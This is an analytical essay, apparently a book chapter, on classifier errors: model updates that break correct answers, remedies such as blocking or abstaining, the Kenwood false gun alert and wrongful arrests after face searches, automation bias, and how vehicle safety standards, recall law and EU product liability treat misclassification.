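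Whether an update helps or harms a customer can depend on the prompt the customer has written. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used language models as classifiers to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. On one set of queries, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent under one prompt, but raised it from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent under another.

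Customers of commercial models often cannot refuse an update. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites estimates that the models' lifetime has shortened from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. All requests to a retired model fail from the shutdown date, so a company that has found and worked around one model's errors has to repeat that work for the next model.

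### Repairs that try to protect the old answers

Developers can train a new version to keep the old one's right answers. Focal distillation, a method from Yan and colleagues, adds a penalty to the loss when the new model's scores differ from the old model's, with a heavier penalty on training images the old model got right.

They tested the penalty by training the same small network on ImageNet twice, once without it and once with it. The penalty cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of the pictures, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. On a second collection, of plants and animals, flips fell from 7.77 to 2.71 per cent. The setting was favourable because the list of classes was fixed, every picture had a label and the old model was available.

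The penalty kept the new model close to the old one, which preserved old mistakes as well as old successes. Since the old model's error rate was 30.24 per cent, the new one must have corrected 6.39 per cent of the pictures without the penalty and only 2.12 per cent with it. This mattered little here because neither copy was better overall, but a developer who wants an update to correct many errors has to balance that aim against keeping the new model close to the old one.

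Averaging the scores of many networks does better on both flips and errors. With ensembles about 16 times as large as the single network, flips fell to 1.70 per cent and the error rate to 26 per cent. Yan and colleagues think such ensembles require too much computation for large-scale use.

For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on component, an adapter, to keep a new model's answers compatible with the old one's. This reduced flips on multiple-choice tasks while mostly keeping the gains in accuracy. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) instead screens updates, aiming to accept one only if it improves accuracy under new conditions without lowering it under earlier ones. Screening requires labelled examples from each set of conditions, and the average accuracy for a set can hide flips within it.

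Sheng and Lu kept the old version running and sent it the 10 per cent of inputs on which the new version seemed most likely to have got worse. In three trials, signals that compared the two versions caught between 27 and 31 per cent of the flips. But the old version also got wrong some inputs that the new one would have got right, so overall accuracy fell slightly in one trial, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 percentage points in the third. That gain was about three programming problems in a test of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. None of these methods can correct one error and guarantee that every other answer stays the same.

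### Blocking an answer: Google Photos

A rule can guarantee that a system never gives a particular answer. In 2015, a couple of months after Google released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, and promised to fix the problem. Two former employees said that Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

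In 2018 Google confirmed that the block was still in place and also covered "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a Wired article archived in the AI Incident Database. Five years later, The New York Times tested Google's photo app with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of them. Apple's photo app behaved much the same way, and Apple declined to comment.

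The block prevented the offensive label by stopping the app from labelling gorillas at all, so its false-alarm rate and its sensitivity for gorillas are both zero. Google's spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The threshold described earlier, which depends on the relative harm of each error, supports his judgment if the offensive label is sufficiently more harmful than a missing one. If one offensive label is a million times as bad as one unlabelled gorilla, the app should show the label only when the probability that it is correct exceeds 99.9999 per cent. Checking that the app's probabilities are that accurate would take millions of labelled pictures.

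By 2023 Google may well have had a model that could reliably tell people from apes. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that both companies could do so but feared for their reputations if the software failed again. When the reporters tested Google Lens, another Google product, on a gorilla, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. That suggests the software recognised the animal and a rule suppressed the name.

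A block also protects only the product that contains it. Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked there at the time. Google fixed the error before customers could use the feature.

It is unclear whether the block is still in place. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature based on its Gemini models, to Photos. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* reports that Google paused the rollout in June 2025 and promised a version that would restore the "speed and recall of the original search". Complaints continued, and in March 2026 Google announced a simple switch back to the old search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated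 by new Gemini AI search feature*, mentions users who could not find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The block could be the cause, but so could the new feature's general weakness.

### Declining to answer

A less drastic remedy is to withhold only the doubtful answers. In selective prediction, a classifier comes with a second function that decides whether to answer or abstain, usually by comparing the classifier's confidence with a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the two quantities that developers trade against each other:

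- Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers.
- Selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which is the error rate if every error counts equally.

A stricter threshold normally lowers both. The rule for setting it compares losses, much as the threshold for sepsis alerts does. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *d*, the system should answer whenever the probability of an error is below *d*.

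In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this idea to ImageNet and got an error rate of 2 per cent at 60 per cent coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the model's five best guesses. For 50,000 pictures, that means about 600 errors in 30,000 answers, and 20,000 pictures with no answer. A photo app can leave those 20,000 unlabelled, but a car travelling at 45 mph cannot wait for a person to classify what is in front of it.

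The threshold works only while the confidence scores are reliable, and a new camera can make them unreliable, as happened with the models that detect diabetic eye disease. If the gun detector gives pictures it classifies with 70 per cent accuracy the same confidence as pictures it used to classify with 98 per cent accuracy, the system will answer them all and get 30 per cent wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that a change in conditions can also make a system abstain too often. Staff would notice if the system left many pictures unanswered, but its confident errors would look the same as its correct answers.

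Teaching a model to abstain can make it fail on questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) counts these failures as negative flips. Its method, ReFrain, leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a veto, with a threshold set by measuring how many correct answers the veto would suppress on images kept out of training. The veto can suppress a correct answer but cannot replace it with a wrong one, so its side effects are easier to predict than those of retraining. It also cannot correct a wrong answer.

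### Errors that nobody reports

Developers can repair only the errors they learn about. When the gun detector raises a false alarm, somebody looks at the picture and finds the mistake, but a miss goes unnoticed unless somebody finds the gun another way. If the developers retrain mainly on reported errors, nearly all the new examples will be labeled "no gun". The detector may then miss more guns, as with the half-hidden rifle, even as the number of reported errors falls.

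Researchers call it the selective labels problem when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, hiring, lending and social media moderation.

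*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but remain hidden from outcomes that never occur. A patient whom the hospital doesn't test still either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could reveal a missed case. A rejected borrower has no loan to repay, so no later record can show whether the rejection was a mistake.

The uncertainty can be very large. Suppose that a lender's software approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them fail to repay. The visible error rate, among approved applicants, is 5 per cent. Each of the 400 rejections was also an error if the applicant would have repaid, so the software made between 30 and 430 errors, and its true error rate is between 3 and 43 per cent. More data on approved customers cannot narrow this range. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that researchers found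 tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate lending algorithms are for all applicants.

One way to get a single figure is to assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs an assumption of this kind for its exact estimates. The assumption fails if the decision-maker knew something the records leave out, as a judge may after seeing a defendant in court.

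The lender could also approve a random sample of the people its software rejects. If 30 out of 40 repaid, about 300 of the 400 rejections were probably mistakes, give or take 50, and the error rate was about 33 per cent. The lender would lose money on the other ten loans, a modest loss for the estimate it would get. But a court could not fairly release defendants at random, and ignoring a random share of a gun detector's alerts would be too dangerous.

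### A repair that held in use

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a repair that improved on the original in live use. At the same sensitivity, its alerts were correct more often. The researchers measured this on patients whose data neither the developer nor the hospitals had used for training.

Several conditions helped. The model screens for one illness, and hospital records usually show within days whether doctors treated a patient for it. Epic's customers also trained the new version on local data, which made the training patients more like the patients it was used on. Few of these conditions hold for a school gun detector, which may never encounter a real gun, or for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

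Negative flips are possible even with this result. Both versions caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at the thresholds compared, but they may not have caught the same cases. Given only those averages, up to 40 per cent of all sepsis cases could be ones that the old version caught and the new one missed, though the real figure is probably much lower. A hospital can measure this by running both versions on the same patients and counting the sepsis cases that only the old one flagged.

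## Why human checks let errors through

Since no repair removes every error, makers and buyers usually rely on people to catch the rest. They argue that the software only provides leads, and that a trained person decides what to do about them. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that, after the false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, the schools superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to and that "humans have to verify" what it flags. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reported that the face-search company Clearview AI tells its users that results are only investigative leads.

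To catch false alarms reliably, a reviewer must judge the evidence without relying on the software's answer, and the reviewer's decision must control what happens next. Under those conditions, a reviewer who recognises 95 per cent of false alarms lets only one in 20 through.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside the school after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged the crisp bag in his hand as a possible gun. The company's staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

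| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

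Officers approached with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon. The district's reviewers had reached the right answer 17 minutes earlier.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident, and The Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal told them she had tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. District officials said principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

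The alert reached the principal before anyone in the district had reviewed it. Under district policy, only the safety office could validate or cancel an alert, and other staff received notifications "for awareness purposes". If the software had held those notifications until the review was over, the principal would never have seen this one. But holding them would also have delayed warning a school about a real gun by a minute or two, which some districts might reasonably find unacceptable. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

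Officials and the company disagree about what set off the false alarm. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* (2025). The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not the bag. The inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because the hospital software that ranked patients by cost was biased even though it did not use race. Testing for bias would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

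In November 2026 four students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, which would mean she knew about it, and that the officers had a picture of Allen but did not examine it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims. Omnilert apologised to the students and replied that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

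The chief executive of VOLT AI, a competitor of Omnilert, has used the incident to promote the company's own system, saying it would never make such an error because a person verifies every identification, according to WTOP's *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026). But people at both Omnilert and the school district had reviewed the Kenwood image. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched another school in the county, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert and again found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

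### Four arrests after a face search

In each of the four cases below, police arrested someone after a face search pointed to the wrong person. All four have sued. Much of what is publicly known about the investigations comes from their lawyers, and the courts have not yet tested it.

| | Result of the search | Evidence against it | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger, Nevada, 2023 | "100 per cent" match with a man banned from a casino | Several identity documents in another name | Several hours in handcuffs, by his account |
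| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | "93 per cent" match | Proof that he was at work that day | One night |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2025 | A police mugshot, and a Facebook profile in a different name | Proof that he was at work in Nebraska | 15 days |
| Angela Lipps, North Dakota, 2025 | A social media photograph | Bank records placing her in Tennessee | Nearly six months, partly over unrelated probation violations |

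Killinger's case is the least disputed. Security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno stopped him because software had matched him to a man they had banned for falling asleep there. He was carrying a Nevada driving licence with his photograph. Police officer Richard Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice in the state's motor vehicle department, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In January 2026 Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needs corroboration and this one had none.

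A rough calculation shows that Killinger's licence should have outweighed the alert. The casino's security director said about 10 per cent of alerts were false, so the odds that an alert was right were nine to one. Suppose that one banned man in 1,000 carries a convincing licence in another name, while almost every innocent visitor carries one in his own. The licence then lowers the odds that Killinger was the banned man to about 1 to 110. Jager instead treated the licence as a sign of a second crime.

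Dillon, of Fort Myers, came under suspicion after a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's more than 300 miles away in Jacksonville Beach. His lawyers say that an officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and that investigators used those grainy pictures for the facial recognition search, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, and the suspect was collecting an order placed in advance. The lawyers believe police never asked McDonald's for the order or payment records, which might have named the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months after Dillon's arrest, and he sued in June 2026.

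Lipps sued the city of Fargo and one of its detectives in September 2026, seeking $10 million. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had run the search with Clearview's software. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her lawyers say that she had never been to North Dakota, that she did not look like the woman in the bank's footage, and that no witness from the banks had identified her. According to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, the picture that police searched with came from a false identity card used in the thefts. If so, even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who may not have been the thief.

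In Osorio's case, a man had tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The software linked his face to a mugshot of Osorio and to the Facebook profile of somebody with another name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, concluded for unrecorded reasons that the mugshot and the profile showed the same person. Judging by the pictures in the court file, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair but otherwise looked different. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky. A grand jury indicted him in March, and prosecutors dropped the case in May.

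On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Because a judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true, the ruling does not decide whether Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, violated the Constitution.

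### How many such arrests are known

No official register of these arrests exists. Journalists and campaigners, notably the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, collect cases from lawsuits and news reports. The highest recent figure is "at least 15" in the United States, which Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* gave without attribution in June 2026. More cases have since come to light, including that of a Jacksonville man whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

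The true number is almost certainly higher than the 15 known cases, because people who never learn that a face search led police to them cannot report it. In Reno, Jager said he had made arrests based on such matches up to hundreds of times. Killinger's lawyers allege that the city's police have made thousands of unlawful arrests this way, although an arrest can be unlawful even when the match is right. The number of searches is also unknown, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases.

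### How a lead becomes a certainty

The record used to decide on an arrest can omit the score from a face search and the quality of the picture police searched with. Dillon's lawyers allege in ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the warrant application omitted the picture's poor quality, his denial, his distinctive facial scars and a search of number-plate records that found no trace of his cars in the area. In the Osorio case, Kilmer's sworn statement said only that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools". Meredith wrote that there was "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio.

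Police in Cleveland, Ohio, also left a face search out of a warrant application, in a 2024 murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert. The trial judge excluded the evidence police found in Tolbert's home, and prosecutors appealed. Nobody has shown that the software picked the wrong man, and police say they found the murder weapon. But a judge who doesn't know about a face search cannot ask how good the picture was.

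At Kenwood, the software flagged an object that might be a gun, and three people decided that it was not one. That cancellation was lost along the way, and the call that reached the responding officers was about a person with a weapon.

A long series of human checks is weaker than it looks when later checkers see only the first one's conclusion. Osorio's case got past a detective, a warrant and a grand jury before it collapsed. Suppose that each of three checks would catch half of all false matches. If the checks were independent, one false match in eight would get through. But if the second and third checkers have nothing new to examine, half would get through.

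### Showing a lookalike to a witness

Police sometimes try to confirm a match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among photographs of other people. A restaurant employee picked Dillon from such a line-up, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). The victim of the Jacksonville car theft picked Jalil Richardson, whom the software had also matched wrongly. The sheriff's office there cites that choice as evidence that the arrest was not simply an AI misidentification, and describes face recognition as one tool among many.

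A line-up normally adds evidence because an innocent suspect has no special reason to look like the culprit. But a face search selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness may pick an innocent suspect because of the same resemblance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspect has a 50 per cent chance of being the culprit, and that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60 per cent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 86 per cent. If an innocent suspect found by face search resembles the culprit enough to be picked 50 per cent of the time, being picked raises it only to 55 per cent. The line-up then adds almost no evidence, although the witness may sound just as sure. In a court brief, ACLU (2024) called an identification that rests only on a face-search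 result "inherently suggestive".

Number-plate records, time cards and bank statements do not have this weakness, because they do not depend on what somebody looks like. Evidence of this type eventually cleared Dillon, Osorio, Lipps and Richardson.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. The ACLU considers Dillon's arrest an example, according to Davis Vanguard's *Federal Lawsuit Challenges Florida Police Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). A single case cannot prove automation bias, because an officer might have been just as careless with an anonymous tip. Experiments can isolate the effect by changing only the machine's answer.

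In an experiment published in *PLOS ONE* in 2020, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked more than 300 volunteers to rate whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale.

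The volunteers were as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones with the labels as without them, so they were still comparing the faces. But the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match, and a "same" label in effect lowered that threshold. Labels attributed to a person had as much influence as labels attributed to a computer, so at least in this task the volunteers were biased towards any earlier decision, not just a machine's. That fits the arrests, where a prosecutor or judge might defer to a detective who had deferred to the software.

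In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They were randomly divided into two groups, one that received correct advice throughout and one that received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The trial was small, and because it had no group working without AI, part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than doctors being misled by bad advice. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect training to make reviewers catch most errors.

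Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even without bias. David White and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who checked lists of candidates from a passport-fraud system made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. An agency that wants a reliable human check therefore has to choose and train its reviewers carefully.

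### Frequent false alarms and little time

People who review alerts see mostly false ones. Since 2023, Omnilert's software has sent staff in Baltimore County thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1 per cent needed a call to the police, according to the inspector general. The students' lawyer claims that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Averaged over the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that would be about one per camera every two years, so even a very low rate per camera would give reviewers false alerts every day.

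Reviewers can respond to such a stream of alerts by ignoring them, as nurses may with sepsis warnings. At Kenwood, the principal instead took a false alarm seriously. She had a picture of what might be an armed student, could not reach the safety staff, and would have faced far more blame for ignoring a real gun than for making an unnecessary call. Weighing the harm of a missed gun against that of a needless call, as with sepsis alerts, could justify calling even if only 1 per cent of alerts are real. But that calculation ignores the reviewers' decision to cancel the alert, and people can easily underestimate the harm of a needless call that brings armed officers to a group of teenagers.

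A former security guard at the Peppermill casino said in a sworn statement that up to half of the face-recognition alerts on his shifts were false and that colleagues regularly joked about them. He described up to a dozen a day with a similarity score of 100 per cent, some showing people who looked nothing alike. He also said managers constantly pressed guards to make arrests based on alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. His figure for false alerts is five times the security director's, and nobody has published the records that would show who is right. If the guard is right, the guards using the system knew how often it failed, while the police treated its matches as identification.

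### Whether the people or the system is at fault

Vendors and some police forces say that the software in these cases produced a lead, as intended, and that somebody then failed to follow procedure. Considerable evidence supports this view. District protocol gave the Kenwood principal no role in deciding whether an alert was real. Under Florence police policy, face recognition could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Lipps's lawyers cite similar policies in West Fargo and at state level. A phone call to an employer could have cleared Osorio before his arrest.

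James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, estimated that face search used "by itself" would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) on behalf of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested. This off-the-cuff figure is far worse than the National Physical Laboratory's results with good photographs of people known to be in the gallery. A defender of face search could cite it to show why officers must investigate further, and a critic could cite it to question basing an arrest on such a tool.

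The ACLU and other critics reply that people predictably trust a confident answer from a computer, so a system that relies on them to doubt it is badly designed. Police policies commonly forbid relying on a face recognition match alone. A model policy from Kentucky League of Cities (2025), for example, states that a face search does not by itself establish probable cause. If officers in several states break similar rules in similar ways, their supervisors and suppliers can foresee the next case. The objection is strongest where a maker uses human review to justify its settings. Omnilert says its software sends anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Such a low threshold is reasonable only if the review works, so the review is part of the design.

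The lawsuits are less divided than the public argument. Dillon, Lipps and Osorio are suing officers or the authorities that employ them. The Kenwood students are the only plaintiffs in the five cases to have named the AI vendor as a defendant. The main disagreement is whether better rules and training would make human checks reliable enough. Jager, who has since attended training, says he would not make the same arrest again, though he has an obvious reason to say so.

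The most useful evidence would be a comparison of wrongful arrests per 1,000 face searches between police forces that enforce corroboration and forces that only have a written policy. Enforcement could mean, for example, that a supervisor refuses any warrant application without evidence independent of the suspect's appearance. If enforcement nearly eliminated the errors, the procedural explanation would look right, but if they continued, the critics' case would be much stronger. A comparison with arrests that began with an anonymous tip would show whether face search is worse than the leads police used before.

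Such a study would have to be large, because even if a police force made 3,000 arrests after face searches with no known errors, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Schools and police could learn faster by slipping known false alarms into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

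Detroit may offer the best natural comparison. Its police made three known wrongful arrests after face searches before the city settled Williams's suit in 2024. Under the settlement, officers may no longer arrest anyone on a search result alone or on a line-up that directly follows one. Because only three cases were known before the change, several years without another would prove little unless the police also published how many searches and arrests they had made.

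## Whether standards and law treat a misclassification as a defect

When an error gets past both the software and the people checking it, a regulator may want a recall and an injured person may want compensation. Both usually depend on whether the product was defective. Car engineers have one safety standard for systems that break and another for systems that work as designed but aren't good enough. That distinction matters less in law, where a product can be defective even if all its code is correct.

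### Three standards and one missed pedestrian

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for car electronics. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. Engineers who use it assume that the intended function is safe, then look for hardware failures and design or coding mistakes that could make the car depart from it.

A car that relies on sensors to understand its surroundings can be dangerous without any such fault. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers two kinds of insufficiency that can cause this danger (ISO, 2022). An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. Either one leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it, much as a particular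 input activates a dormant fault. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency may be "misclassification by algorithm".

Here is how these definitions apply to a camera system that misses a pedestrian:

| Why the system misses the pedestrian | Type of cause | Standard |
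|---|---|---|
| A circuit in the camera fails | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| New code swaps the red and blue grids | Coding mistake | ISO 26262 |
| A large umbrella hides the pedestrian's outline | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| The specification covers pedestrians only at crosswalks | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |

The boundary between functional insufficiencies and faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 covers, but it keeps them separate because they need different remedies. For example, a backup circuit can take over when the first one breaks, but a second copy of a model will probably repeat the first one's misclassification.

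ISO 21448 also covers some of the human failures described earlier. It treats falling asleep while supervising an automated system as a foreseeable misuse that designers should consider. The standard includes remote assistance in its scope, so a maker applying it to a robotaxi would have to plan for a remote agent who gives the wrong answer about a school bus.

A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its insufficiencies. In the table, it would apply to the trained model that failed because of the umbrella. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as software that tunes an engine.

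ISO says it cannot set detailed requirements for AI because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Each maker must instead build an assurance argument, which is a case, backed by evidence, that its AI component leaves no unreasonable risk. ISO has marked ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and in February 2026 it listed a proposal for a new part of ISO/PAS 8800 on definitions and concepts (ISO, 2026).

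None of these standards requires a classifier to be right every time. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer uses traffic statistics to set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum of one accident per given number of kilometres. A single misclassification does not show that the car fails this criterion, just as it does not show a failure to meet Kuwajima and colleagues' requirements.

### Recalls without a known cause

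The Safety Act, the US federal statute on vehicle defects, protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, injury and death arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. In an enforcement bulletin on how it applies the statute to automated driving, NHTSA (2016) counts software, including code, data and later updates, as vehicle equipment.

NHTSA can find a defect from a component's performance record alone, without identifying an engineering cause. NHTSA's bulletin bases this on a 1975 court ruling about General Motors wheels. A vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable misuse. The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large percentage. The agency considers the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, the component's importance to safety, and how severe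 the harm could be.

A low error rate is therefore a weak defence for a large fleet. If 3,000 robotaxis each met two stopped school buses a day and wrongly passed one bus in 1,000, the fleet would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would break the law six times a day on average.

If engineers know the cause, the agency can find a defect before anything has failed. An investigator who finds a dangerous mistake in braking code can therefore act on the code alone, but usually has to wait for a record of failures when nobody can trace a misclassification to a cause.

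A recall also requires the defect to create an unreasonable risk. The agency considers whether the defect is likely to lead to a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. That number can be tiny if the hazard is severe. In a case about carburettors that could start engine fires, a court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable.

Waymo's school-bus recall fits this approach, since the company reported no collisions and described a wrong priority between two rules. Its claim that the updated cars did better than human drivers fits less well, because the bulletin compares components with similar components and vehicles with their peers. It does not list human drivers as a benchmark, though it does not rule out that comparison. The bulletin describes the agency's view and does not create binding rules.

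### Recalls of AI medical devices

In a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They linked 60 of the devices, or about 6 per cent, to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused more than half of the recalls. About 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation.

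These figures do not give a misclassification rate. A measurement error can come from a trained model, a faulty sensor or an ordinary coding mistake in the same device. The number of recalls also does not measure how many patients received a wrong result or how many scans the devices read correctly.

The other 94 per cent of devices may make many errors too, since there is no obvious reason to recall a device that errs only as often as its maker said it would. Some of the devices were also too new for anyone to have found problems. The early recalls are a reason to test devices more thoroughly before sale, but they cannot show how many errors that testing would have prevented.

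### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. Liability under the directive is "no-fault", so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive treats software as a product. Under its preamble, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, however, so the directive does not cover the content of an e-book. Courts may have to decide whether it covers dangerous advice from a chatbot.

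A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions and its foreseeable use. Several of the listed circumstances matter particularly for classifiers:

- If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to do so. A gun detector that misses a gun is an obvious candidate.
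- A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to go on learning after its sale.
- A better version does not by itself make the older one defective, so a claimant cannot win merely by showing that this year's model would have recognised the pedestrian.

Makers remain responsible for as long as they can update the software. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect was caused by software under the maker's control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. If a bad update makes a company's cars drive worse, the company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that they drove well when new.

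Another defence protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software that the maker still controls, that time extends beyond the date of sale. A maker might plausibly argue that nobody could have foreseen the first failure of an unusual kind, but the argument looks much weaker after 20 customers have reported the same failure. Member states can keep or introduce exceptions that remove this defence.

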